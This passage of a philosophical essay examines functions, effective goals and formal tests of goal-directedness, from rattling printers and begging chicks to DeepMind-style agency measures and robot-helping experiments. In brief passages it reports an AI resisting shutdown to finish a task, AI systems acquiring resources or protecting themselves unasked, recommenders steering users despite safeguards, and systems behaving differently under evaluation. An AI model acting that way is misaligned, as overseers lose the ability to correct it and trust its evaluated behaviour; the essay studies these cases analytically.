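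Repair keeps a machine going but doesn't copy it. Garson's own theory doesn't require copying, a requirement he considers arbitrary. Neurons don't reproduce, but some outlast others because of their shape or connections. An infant may learn that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one, and keep the piercing cry for that reason. In both cases, he argues, lasting longer because of an effect is enough to make that effect a function.

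Critics replied with the example of rocks on a beach. Hard rocks outlast soft ones because they are hard, but nobody thinks that their hardness is for resisting erosion, or that a hard rock that wears away has malfunctioned. Garson first answered that selection happens only within a population, whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, and that rocks on a beach aren't a population in this sense. Karen Neander pointed out that rocks in a pile do affect one another when waves rub them together. Garson then required each member to interact with many others, and critics offered a rockfall and a rock tumbler as counterexamples. In his latest version, members must affect one another by using common resources, as animals do around a pool of water, which excludes rocks grinding together because they share no resource.

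Pierrick Bourrat asked why rocks need excluding, when one could treat them as an uninteresting case. Garson replies that a theory of function should fit how biologists use the word, and they don't say that rocks malfunction. He also points out that requiring that things be copied doesn't remove the problem. Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that, by an accident of its design, duplicates any ball bearing that falls into certain gaps. Smooth bearings fall in more often and so multiply, but few would say that smoothness is *for* falling into gaps.

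In 1975 Robert Cummins rejected the assumption behind all these theories, that naming a thing's function explains why it is there. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* quotes him calling what the heart does "causally irrelevant to its presence", since a heart can't pump until it exists. For Cummins, when someone is trying to explain a capacity of a larger system, a part's function is what it contributes to that capacity. The heart's function is pumping when explaining circulation, but it could be thumping when explaining how doctors use stethoscopes.

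Defenders of selection can answer Cummins by pointing to earlier hearts, whose pumping helps to explain why there are hearts now. In Garson's example, a zebra's stripes seem to deter biting flies, and stripes are common among zebras today because they did so in the past. He doubts that this explains why any particular zebra has stripes, but he thinks function statements usually concern the population. Cummins's account has more difficulty with malfunction, because a part that contributes nothing seems to have no function that it could fail to perform.

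The invented office, where the staff service the printer that rattles and scrap the one that fades, separates the theories well.

| Account | Is the rattle for getting new rollers? | If worn rollers make no noise, is that a malfunction? | Must there be a designer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | Yes, if the rattle is still there because it brings the staff | Hard to say, since a silent part no longer does what it is supposedly there for | No |
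| Millikan | No, unless someone copies printers because of the rattle | Only if there has been such copying | No, but a designer can supply a derived function |
| Garson | Yes, if the printers depend on the same limited supply of repairs | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| Cummins | Yes, in an account of how the office keeps printers running | Probably not, because the part then contributes nothing | No |

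If Garson's theory is right, a rattle that nobody planned might be a defect by the engineers' standard even though it has acquired a function by selection. Garson accepts conflicts of this kind. In his example, the brain's reward system evolved to pursue things like food and sex, but may acquire through learning the function of pursuing cocaine instead.

### Loud failures and silent ones

A calculation helps to show how far this could go. The numbers are invented. Suppose that two designs of machine, one loud and one silent, each fail in 20% of months. Owners notice when a loud machine fails and repair it 90% of the time. They repair a failed silent machine only 30% of the time, and they scrap every machine they don't repair. If $f$ is the chance of failing in a month and $r$ the chance of repair after a failure, a machine's chance of surviving the month is

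$$1 - f(1 - r).$$

A loud machine therefore has a 98% chance of surviving each month, and a silent one has an 86% chance. At those rates, about 78% of the loud machines survive twelve months, but only 16% of the silent ones do. If the owners started with equal numbers, a visitor at the end of the year would find almost five loud machines for every silent one, and might well conclude that machines last by breaking down noisily.

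A third design shows why that would be a mistake. It fails in only 1% of months, and owners repair 30% of its failures, the same share as for the silent machines. About 92% of these machines last the year. An equally reliable but loud version would do better, at about 99%. According to the formula, failing less often always helps, unless owners repair every failure, in which case it makes no difference. Selection by repair favours noticeable failures over silent ones, but it doesn't favour failing over working.

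For failure itself to be favoured, a breakdown would have to bring a machine something that working machines don't get. Suppose a machine that works all month still has a chance $h$ of being lost, perhaps because of hidden wear that nobody checks for, or because the owner forgets it and clears it out. Suppose also that a repair removes this risk for the month. The chance of survival becomes

$$(1 - f)(1 - h) + fr,$$

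and failing more often helps only if $r$ is greater than $1 - h$. In other words, a machine must be more likely to survive a month with a breakdown than a month without one. With loud machines, which owners repair 90% of the time, the hidden risk has to exceed 10% a month. If it is 15%, about 16% of the loud machines last the year, compared with 14% of machines that never fail. That is a small advantage, and it appears only where nearly everything is lost within a year anyway.

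Even then, signaling for service without breaking down would be better. If machines signaled in 20% of months while still working, and owners came 90% of the time, about 21% of the machines would last the year. The smoke alarm's low-battery chirp works roughly like this, because it starts while the alarm can still sound. So a breakdown is better only if people ignore every milder signal.

Breakdowns could also lead to more copies of a machine being built. A manufacturer may earn more from repairs than from sales, and build more of whichever models earn the most. Models that often break in ways customers will pay to fix could then become more common, even though each machine is less durable. The manufacturer might choose these models from its accounts alone, without noticing why they earn so much. If a manager notices and carries on, the manufacturer intends the breakdowns.

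If one accepts Garson's theory, the noise in this calculation has no function, because each machine's fate is independent of the others', as with rocks on a beach. The noise could have a function if the machines depended on the same technician. Suppose there are 100 machines of each kind. In the first month 20 of each fail, and the technician repairs 18 loud ones and 6 silent ones. If the technician has time for only 24 repairs, the loud machines use up time that would otherwise have been enough to repair all 20 silent ones. If the technician had time for more repairs but still made only these 24, the same machines would survive the month, but on Garson's view the noise would have no function.

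The looser idea of an effective goal avoids this odd result. Either way, the noise tends to bring about repairs, which help explain why the loud machines are still there. The idea doesn't obviously extend to rocks. A hard rock survives because it is hard, without causing anything else that preserves it.

### Chicks that beg

Some real animals behave much like the loud machine. Nestling birds gape and call when they are hungry, and in many species the parents bring more food to chicks that beg harder. Young mammals separated from their mothers give distress calls that bring the mother back. It would be strange to say that a day-old chick plans to influence its parents, and the explanation doesn't require it. Chicks whose calls brought food tended to survive and have chicks that called. A cuckoo chick can even steer birds against their own interests. Its rapid call resembles that of a whole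 brood of reed warblers, and its foster parents work to feed it as if it were a whole brood.

The result of the calculation holds for chicks too. Selection has favoured calling when hungry but not hunger itself, since a chick that is always well fed does best. A chick can also beg harder than its hunger warrants, somewhat like the machine that signals for service before it needs any. The effort of calling and the risk of attracting predators probably limit this exaggeration.

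The comparison is weaker on how the calls arose. Chicks' calls differ partly for genetic reasons, so selection can favor some calls over others. Printers of one model leave the factory almost identical, and the differences in how they fail come largely from wear and accident. A repair can even remove the difference that prompted it, if the new rollers are of a quieter kind.

Unlike a chick that survives, which may go on to have offspring, a printer that survives has none. Butler's clover is a partial answer, because people could do the copying. But the bee carries pollen from the particular flower it visited, while a factory works from drawings that don't record what happened to one printer in one office, so a rattle caused by wear isn't passed on to new printers. Repair can therefore only affect which existing printers survive. Once the silent ones are gone, selection ends, and it can't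 make the rattle any better at bringing help, whereas begging calls have had many generations in which to improve.

Manufacturers sometimes learn from machines in use, through warranty claims and fault records, but they mostly use what they learn to remove faults. Butler's earlier essay *Darwin Among the Machines* says that useless leftover parts are rarer in machines than in animals because human selection acts more promptly than natural selection. His example of a leftover is the base of a tobacco pipe, which was once broad and flat so that the bowl could rest on a table, but has since shrunk to a rudiment. An engineer can remove an annoying rattle from next year's model much faster than the pipe's base shrank through disuse.

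Garson's infant is in one respect a closer parallel to a machine than the chick, since the infant can keep a cry that worked without having descendants. An ordinary printer has no comparable process, because the noise of one jam doesn't make the next one louder. A system that learns from its users may have such a process. Text is also so easy to copy that selection among chatbot personas could resemble the chick's begging more closely than anything a printer does. Stranded robotaxis also get people to help them, but whether that resembles begging depends on how the help affects later robotaxis.

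### Goals of its own

A different objection is that no history of repairs, however long, would give a machine a goal of its own. In 2013 Daniel Nicholson, like Nahas, distinguished the purposes that people give to artefacts from the purposes that organisms have of their own. López-Díaz and Gershenson develop this distinction into a theory of agency in *A Matter of Time* (2026). Like Bedau, they think that holding a steady condition is too weak a test, since even a hurricane can do that. In a living cell, by contrast, processes within the cell produce its working parts, such as enzymes and membranes. Each part lasts only for a time, so the cell has to renew it before it stops working. The cell has a stake in what its parts do because their work keeps it in existence.

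The rattling printer does badly by this standard, because its parts don't make one another and a technician has to bring the rollers from outside. Infants and clover also depend on others, but an infant turns milk into its own tissue, and clover grows its own leaves whether or not a bee comes. The printer can't repair itself even with a box of new rollers beside it.

López-Díaz and Gershenson allow that a synthetic, non-living system could be an agent if it could renew its own parts, much as living things do, and anticipate its needs. They also discuss viruses and prions, which can't maintain themselves alone but take part in agent-like processes inside a host. A printer and the people who mend it form a loosely similar partnership, though if anything in it maintains itself, it is the office rather than the printer.

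Like Jonas's objection, this is a good reason to deny that a printer has a stake in its own repair, but not to deny that repairs explain why it is still there. López-Díaz and Gershenson worry that if observers can attribute agency wherever they can identify a preferred state, the word "agency" no longer distinguishes norms a system produces from functions people assign to it. That worry is reasonable, so calling repair the printer's effective goal shouldn't be taken to mean that the printer is an agent.

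*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) also holds that an artefact's ends come from outside, but uses the idea to explain how artefacts come to do things their makers never wanted. For Aristotle, a natural thing has its own inner source of change, and an artefact, as such, does not. A wooden bed can burn, but only because it is wood. The bed is for sleeping only because its maker arranged it that way, so nothing within it holds it to that purpose. An artefact, Fourie writes, can "malfunction relative to intention while still operating according to its actual structure". The PR2 robot may have been doing that when it went looking for an outlet even though its batteries were full.

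Fourie mainly discusses advanced AI systems that might seek resources or protect themselves although nobody gave them those aims. He explains many such cases through Aristotle's idea of *hypothetical necessity*, or what must be so for an end to be achieved. If there is to be a house, there must be bricks and beams. Similarly, a system given a long task where resources are scarce may have to acquire resources to finish it. Fourie concludes that such tendencies are not malfunctions and that people should manage them, for instance by making a system plan less far ahead, rather than expect to eliminate them. Other unplanned behaviour is accidental, like the meeting in Aristotle's story where a man goes to market for vegetables and runs into someone who repays him a debt.

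Whether this is "no malfunction" depends on the standard. A system that hoards resources may be failing badly if judged by what its makers wanted.

Hypothetical necessity also explains what a thing needs but not how it gets it. A house needs bricks, but that need doesn't make anyone deliver them. In a trained AI system, training can provide the link between needing something and getting it, because training strengthens behaviour that gets the task done. A jammed printer needs a repair in the same sense, and the link has to come from a designer who built in a signal, or from a history in which such signals kept printers of that kind in use. Without either, a person who clears the jam is like the debtor at the market, there for their own reasons, and the printer benefits by accident.

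## Formal tests for goals and intentions

Dennett's view ties goals to prediction, but it leaves open how much attributing a goal to a system must improve predictions before the system counts as having it. Since 2018, researchers at the AI company DeepMind and several British universities have tried to answer this by calculation. Their tests take a model of a system and its surroundings and produce a probability, a score, or a yes-or-no answer. A thermostat is a useful trial case because all it does is compare the room's temperature with a set level and switch the heater on when the room is too cold.

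### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing the same behaviour. A *device* description is a rule that links inputs to outputs. An *agent* description names a goal and assumes that the system mostly chooses actions that serve it. An observer lists possible descriptions of each kind, gives each a weight, and works out how probable they make the observed behaviour. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance that the system is an agent. For an observer who starts out undecided, it is

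$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability of the behaviour under all the agent descriptions taken together, and $M_d$ is its probability under the device descriptions.

In the most general version, each extra bit of length halves a description's weight, which favours describing a system by its goal when the mechanical description is long. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, contains a network whose mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, but the program's play is easy to describe by saying that it wants to win. For a falling stone, the mechanical description is simpler, because anyone who says that the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola.

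Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on a "knife edge" between device and agent, because the rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room close to the set temperature" are about equally simple. The probability that it is an agent should therefore stay near one half.

They tried a simpler version of the test on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions let the triangle react only to its last move and whatever was in front of it, while the agent descriptions gave it one of the balloons as a goal. When the triangle ran in circles, the odds strongly favoured a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away. A triangle that followed the walls was classed as a device,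 but the list of goals contained only balloons, so the test could not have found a goal of following walls.

The test also depends only on what a system actually did. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that the test could therefore count a lucky accident as a goal. For example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe blocks it as well as something that was trying to.

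### What if the world worked differently?

Kenton and colleagues propose instead that a system is an agent if it would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. The rock does not meet this test, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit does, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

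Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. If it chooses to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, compared with 30% if it chooses to go left. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and lets the mouse find this out, a mouse that wants cheese will start going left.

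In symbols, let $\tilde{D}$ be the rule by which the mouse decides and $\tilde{U}$ the rule by which its position leads to cheese. The test looks for two settings of $\tilde{U}$, $u$ and $u'$, such that

$$P(\tilde{D} \mid do(\tilde{U} = u)) \neq P(\tilde{D} \mid do(\tilde{U} = u')),$$

with all the other rules held fixed. The word *do* means that the experimenter sets the rule instead of waiting for it to change. The difference must also disappear when the mouse's choice no longer affects anything, because otherwise the mouse might be changing its behaviour for some unrelated reason.

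The same method can separate ends from means. If the mouse's final position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse should stop adjusting to the ice, which would show that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. One could test the PR2 robot that plugged itself in when its batteries were full by cutting the power to the outlets and letting it learn that they were dead. If it still adjusted its route to plug in, its goal was to be plugged in, but if it gave up on outlets, its goal was to charge.

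The thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat most software trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a score, the same way, because the training process adapts but the finished program usually doesn't.

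Suppose a driverless car halts whenever a door is open, and its operator pays people to come and close the door. If halting never brought anyone, the car would follow the same rule and halt just as often. On this test, summoning help is therefore not the car's goal, even if help comes every time. Summoning help is the operator's goal, because the operator would presumably stop paying if the payments brought nobody, and would send its own staff or fit motors to the doors instead. But the operator didn't necessarily make the car halt *in order to* summon help. If it would keep the halting rule for safety even if nobody ever came, it has a different reason for the rule.

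The test examines why a system acts as it does, so it can miss a goal that explains only why the system is still around. The rattling printer fails the test because it would rattle just as loudly in an office where nobody could hear it, although the repairs explain why it has survived. The result may change if the test includes the process that determines which printers stay, as Kenton and colleagues do with the thermostat's design. If the staff had serviced quiet printers and scrapped noisy ones, the office would now have quiet printers, so the office's stock of printers adapts to the effects of noise even though no single printer does.

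Kenton and colleagues also used their method to check a proposed safeguard for recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see. Earlier work had suggested training a recommender on clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of on real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. They found that whether this works depends on how the user model was built. If engineers built it from records of how people had responded to recommendations, a change in how content shifts opinions would change the model's predictions and therefore the recommendations. On this test, the recommender would then be influencing people in a goal-directed way despite the safeguard.

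### How much a goal improves the prediction

The car either passes the Kenton test or fails it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead gives a score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

A system can pursue a goal badly, so the calculation allows for every level of success. For each level, it finds the policy that does that well but is otherwise as random as possible, which avoids assuming anything else about the system. It then takes whichever of these policies best predicts the real behaviour. For one decision with $n$ options, the score is

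$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi'(D \mid \text{what the system observes}) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $D$ is its choice, $U$ is the goal, and $\pi'$ ranges over the as-random-as-possible policies. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over what the system actually does. For several decisions, one adds up the terms.

In their example, a mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The policy that best predicts the mouse also does so 80% of the time. The average natural logarithm of the probability this policy gives to the mouse's actual choice is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

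The definition can be applied to a thermostat, though MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss one. Suppose the room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half, and the thermostat always switches the heater correctly. If the goal is a comfortable room, this thermostat scores the full 0.69. A thermostat whose heater is stuck on scores zero, because the goal predicts its behaviour no better than a coin toss. But a thermostat wired backwards, which heats the room only when it is too warm, also scores 0.69. The measure gives the same score to a system that reliably defeats a goal as to one that reliably achieves it, since neither result looks like an accident. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest making the score negative for any system that does worse than chance.

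The driverless car shows how the score can mislead. Suppose that a door is open half the time, and that the car halts whenever a door is open and drives off otherwise. Suppose too that someone comes whenever it halts with a door open, and never at other times. The goal of getting help predicts every halt but not what the car does when its doors are closed, so it scores 0.35. The safety goal of driving if and only if the doors are closed predicts everything the car does and scores 0.69. The goal of getting help still gets a positive score, although the car would halt in the same way if nobody ever came. If an observer had records only of cars with open doors, both goals would score 0.69.

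MacDermott and colleagues recognise this weakness. A false goal can predict behaviour well under ordinary conditions because it correlates with the true one, and they suggest that interventions like Kenton's might distinguish the two. The score also depends on which outcomes one measures. A language model would get the highest possible score for the goal of producing whatever text it produces, but that score would be uninformative. If a system pursues something that nobody thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low. They therefore interpret MEG as measuring how much *evidence* a set of variables provides for goal-directedness, so a low score does not show that a system has no goal.

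In their small experiments, a simulated agent on a grid of 40 squares had to reach a goal region and avoid a cliff, while wind sometimes blew it off course. The best policy scored 37.8 when the region was one square and 18.9 when it was four, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that a system was aiming for it. When the researchers let a program search for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed above 32 throughout. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the one they had given it predicted its path better.

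### A formal stand-in for intention

The Kenton test can separate effects that a system adjusts its behaviour to produce from incidental ones, but it doesn't say what it takes to intend an outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a formal definition. An agent intended to cause an outcome $o$ with an action $a$ if guaranteeing that some other action $a'$ would also cause $o$ would make $a'$ just as good for the agent. As an inequality, the idea is

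$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a', \text{ with } o \text{ guaranteed}] \ge \mathbb{E}[U \mid a],$$

where $\mathbb{E}[U]$ is how well the agent expects to do by its own preferences. Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so she intends their growth.

The definition separates intended effects from side effects that the agent foresees. In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because if he were going to get it anyway, leaving the garage alone would be just as good for him. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. The definition also gives the natural result for the smoke alarm. The designers intend people to replace weak batteries,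 because if people were certain to do so anyway, the designers wouldn't need the chirp. They don't intend people to pull the battery out, because a guarantee that people would do so would give the designers no reason to leave out the chirp.

Ward and colleagues then refine the definition to handle harder cases. Someone may give to charity to help people, to impress friends and to pay less tax, when no single reason would have been enough. Under the refined definition, the three outcomes can count together as intended, but only if they are the smallest set that would have been enough to motivate the gift. The donor also receives the charity's newsletter, but this outcome is not intended because the other three were enough without it. A further condition excludes outcomes that would have happened by chance whatever the agent did.

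Steps toward a goal count as intended too. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, and if it resists being switched off so that it can deliver the coffee, it also intends to stay on. A robot that asked a passer-by to plug it in so that it could finish its work would likewise intend to be plugged in, provided that it would not have asked if someone was going to plug it in anyway. On this definition, a machine could intend people to look after it without valuing their care for its own sake.

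The thermostat again does worse than the mouse. Suppose the sun is certain to warm a cold room within ten minutes. Alice would leave the heating off if all she wanted was a warm room in ten minutes. The thermostat would switch the heater on, because it responds to the present temperature and not to what is going to happen. Nothing in an ordinary thermostat corresponds to an expectation that the heater will warm the room, though one could write down a model in which the thermostat has that expectation, prefers warm rooms, and therefore intends the warmth.

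This difficulty affects more than thermostats. The main version of the definition uses the agent's picture of the world, so someone has to establish that the agent has one. Ward and colleagues also give a version that infers intention from how behaviour changes when circumstances do. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always makes the best choice, even after such changes, and adapts only to satisfy its preferences better. Real systems may not meet that condition. The definition is closer to Davidson's account of intention than to Baker's, since it requires something like beliefs and preferences but no thought about oneself. It is therefore a formal stand-in for intention. Researchers can use it to identify which outcomes would be a system's reasons if the system had reasons, but not to show that a machine has a mental state of aiming at anything.

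### Can anyone measure a goal objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. A score, they say, describes how well a system fits the model an observer has chosen for it, not a property of the system itself. Some of their counterexamples concern how MEG handles extreme cases. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse searching for cheese and a mouse wandering at random both score zero. That seems fair for a measure of evidence, but it means MEG cannot detect a search for something that isn't there. Taylor's example of a search for missing matches raised the same problem for the 1943 definition of purpose.

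Their argument about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or food now but not later. These descriptions differ in their conditions, but the mouse's behaviour in one maze fits them all. More experiments can rule out some descriptions, but there are always further conditions to add. The grid experiment illustrates the problem, since a goal narrower than the official one predicted the agent's behaviour better.

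They also point out that the simplest models contain only one agent. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become too large to carry out. This matters for machines that steer people, because people change how they respond to a machine as they get used to it, and the machine's operator or training process may then respond to those changes.

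Looking inside a system may not avoid these problems. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to identify the task from a network's internal numbers. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different arrangements of numbers can serve the same goal. The experiment only weakly supports such a general claim, because it tested very simple networks and two kinds of program for reading them. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the failure might come from the programs.

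The tests' inventors had already acknowledged much of this objection. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective, and Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the model includes. But a result isn't arbitrary just because it depends on a choice of model. Speed depends on a frame of reference, yet two people who agree on the frame can measure a car's speed and find that one of them was wrong. The comparison is imperfect because physics provides exact rules for converting between frames, and nobody has such rules for models of goals.

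The tests remain useful for comparing named goals within a stated model, as with the car's two scores. The Kenton test also leads to a practical experiment in which an observer changes what an action brings about and sees whether the system then acts differently. The observer chooses the change, but whether the car still halts when nobody comes does not depend on the observer. Rajcic and Søgaard accept such measures as tools if researchers state the assumptions openly and use the measures only where they fit. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations of many agents, though they admit that a simulation may go out of date as people find new uses for AI.

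### A rating scale for functional intentionality

A more recent proposal gives up on finding a system's exact goal and rates how much the system behaves as if it had intentions. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, want regulators and companies to be able to decide how much human supervision an AI system needs. Their Functional Intentionality Test rates a system from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities:

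- purpose, or keeping to a stable objective;
- foresight, or anticipating later consequences;
- volition, or starting actions that nobody asked for;
- temporal commitment, or sticking to a plan over time and through interruptions;
- coherence, or choosing means that consistently fit the end.

The overall score is the average, $(P + F + V + T + C)/5$. A score below 1 puts a system at level 0, and a score of 3.6 or more puts it at level 4, the highest. To rate a system, evaluators would give it planning problems and long tasks that require software tools, and would disrupt its work to see whether it kept to its plan. Chiappetta and Mahari stress that these qualities depend on design choices. A developer could lower a system's score by limiting its memory or how far ahead it plans.

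The paper applies the test only to an imaginary AI that drafts contracts for a lawyer, not to a real system, and gives it about 3.0, or level 3. It describes the thresholds as provisional, says that nobody has checked whether different raters would agree, and warns that a system might behave differently under evaluation than in use. A thermostat's score, for example, could vary widely between raters. A generous rater might give it full marks for purpose, temporal commitment and coherence and nothing for the rest, for a score of 2.4, or level 2. A stricter rater might give it only 1 for each of those three qualities, for a score of 0.6, or level 0.

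Because the rating is an average, a system with no foresight could also score 3.2 and reach level 3 by getting full marks on everything else, even though on Ward's definition an agent can't intend an outcome that it doesn't expect its action to cause. The rating applies to the system as a whole, so it might justify closer supervision of the contract-drafting AI, but the lawyer could not use it to tell whether the AI was aiming at a harmful clause or produced it as a side effect.

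## Experiments on how people respond to failing machines

Experiments on failing devices examine the people around the machine, whereas the formal tests examine the machine itself. The experiments test whether failure leads people to see a mind or an intention in a machine, and whether it leads them to serve it. Either response can occur without the other. Someone may believe a printer jammed out of spite and leave it jammed, or push a stalled car without thinking that the car wants anything.

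### Seeing a mind in a faulty machine

In 1948 the humorist Paul Jennings invented a mock philosophy called resistentialism, with the slogan "Things are against us". *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) offers an explanation for why people see minds in machines. People want to understand, predict and control what is around them, a drive that psychologists call *effectance motivation*. They know a lot about how people think, so they apply that knowledge to devices that baffle them. In Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me*, co-author Nicholas Epley gives the example of drivers who think no more about their car when it starts, but give it a mind and get angry at it when it doesn't.

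Only the first of the six studies dealt with real malfunctions. Waytz and colleagues asked 49 students how often their computers had problems and how much the computers seemed to have minds of their own. They asked another 63 students how much their computers seemed to behave as if they had beliefs and desires. In both groups, students who reported more trouble also gave higher ratings. The correlation was 0.52 in the first group and 0.34 in the second, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. But students with troublesome computers may also differ in how well they understand computers or how long they have owned theirs, which could explain the correlation. The influence could also run the other way, if people who think of their computer as wilful remember its faults better.

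The next study varied predictability. Thirty-two people each read descriptions of 30 robotic gadgets, half of them predictable and half unpredictable. One gadget was Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some readers were told that its owner could program it either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. Others were told only that it would do one or the other. Readers then rated how far each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7. They were instructed to take the questions literally. The unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69. The difference was statistically reliable, but both averages are near the bottom of the scale, so people credited even the unpredictable gadgets with very little mind.

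In another study, 55 visitors to a Chicago museum used a computer to ask Asimo, a humanoid robot, ten yes-or-no questions. The computer ignored the questions and gave five yeses and five noes, eight yeses and two noes, or two yeses and eight noes, depending on the version, in random order. Visitors rated Asimo's mind at 1.87 out of 5 when the answers were evenly split, 1.57 when most were yes and 1.26 when most were no. In pairwise comparisons, only the difference between the evenly split and mostly-no versions was statistically significant.

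This study helps to separate unpredictability from failure. The robot was broken in all three versions, since its answers had nothing to do with the questions, but the versions differed in how hard it was to guess the next answer. The separation isn't perfect, because the mostly negative robot may have happened to be right more often, as Waytz and colleagues suggest.

People may also not mean their ratings literally, since "a mind of its own" is an ordinary way of describing something that won't do as it's told. To test this, Waytz and colleagues scanned the brains of 23 people while they rated the gadgets. The unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is active when people think about other minds. This activity might have had another cause, because the region also responds to rewards and prediction errors,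 and the participants had just memorised which gadgets were unpredictable. But it rose and fell together with activity in other regions involved in thinking about minds. The researchers concluded that seeing a mind in a gadget "may not be mere metaphor".

The last two studies tested the explanation itself. In one, 63 people watched videos of a robot, and the researchers offered some of them a dollar for each correct prediction of its next move. These people rated its mind at 2.20 out of 7, compared with 1.65 among those who only watched, although the robot behaved identically for both groups. In the other, 42 people described a puppy, a robot, Clocky and some moving shapes, treating two of the four as if they had humanlike minds and the other two as a strict behaviourist would. They felt better able to understand and predict the two they had humanised. Nobody checked whether their predictions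 came true, though, and Dennett's intentional stance is supposed to be justified by successful prediction.

Unpredictable behaviour makes people slightly readier to see a mind in a machine. It is less clear that failure alone does. A printer that jams on every tenth page is faulty but predictable, whereas Clocky, an unpredictable alarm clock, works exactly as described. If unpredictability is the cause, Clocky should seem more wilful than the printer, but none of the six studies made that comparison. The averages also combine intentions with consciousness and emotions, so they don't show how many people thought a gadget intended anything.

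Seeing a mind in a machine also doesn't necessarily make people look after it. The readers who attributed more of a mind to the unpredictable gadgets also rated them less attractive and less efficient. People can also respond to a failure in ways that don't repair it. Waytz and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 79% of people scolded their computers for failing to do what they wanted and 73% cursed them.

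### A robot that kept getting lost

*Help, Anyone?* (Bajones, Weiss and Vincze, 2016) tested whether people would keep helping a robot that kept failing. Nineteen pairs of people built Lego models at desks on either side of a screen, while Hobbit, a wheeled robot 1.4 metres tall, showed them instructions and carried bricks between them. The researchers told the participants that the robot worked by itself, but an operator in the next room was driving it with a game controller.

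The first ten minutes went smoothly. On every second trip during the next twenty minutes, the robot lost its position, couldn't reach its destination or got stuck against an obstacle. Each time, it described the problem and what to do about it, both aloud and on its screen, as in "I'm stuck. Please push me away from the obstacle." The last ten minutes of the session had no planned faults.

The robot requested help 112 times, and every time at least one member of the pair provided it. Bajones and colleagues conclude that all 38 people were willing to help repeatedly. But one pair left several requests unanswered and then called back the experimenter, who explained that they should just follow the robot's instructions. After that they helped every time.

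People could have at least three reasons to push a robot back to its dock. They may need it for their own task, they may be doing what they think the experimenter wants, or its apparent distress may prompt them to help, much as a chick's call prompts its parents. The Lego study can't be used to separate these reasons, because all three were present. Both partners needed the robot to finish their models. They were paid volunteers in a laboratory, and they had watched the experimenter push the robot before the start. The robot's messages described it as lost or stuck, and the study had no comparison group in which it stopped without sending a message. The experimenter's word clearly mattered at least for the pair who called the experimenter in, because the robot's messages alone hadn't been enough.

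In 101 of the 112 cases, the person who had last given the robot a command helped it. Bajones and colleagues think this person felt more responsible for the robot. But that person was also likely to be the one waiting for a brick or an instruction, so needing the robot would explain the pattern about as well. In nine of the pairs, one partner directed the building and the other followed. The researchers expected the directors to help more, because they had more control over the task, but found no significant difference.

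Other details suggest that people helped more to finish the task than out of sympathy. The robot's frequent requests soon annoyed them, especially when it needed help on its last trip. Some people who had finished their own part of the work watched the robot and started toward it before it asked for help. They may have done so out of concern, or because they were impatient to finish the model.

Ratings of the robot's intelligence fell by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a five-point scale during the faulty phase and then recovered. The fall wasn't statistically significant, which Bajones and colleagues take as an encouraging sign that frequent faults don't badly damage people's opinion of a robot they can fix. But they note that the sample was small, so the study could easily have missed a real drop.

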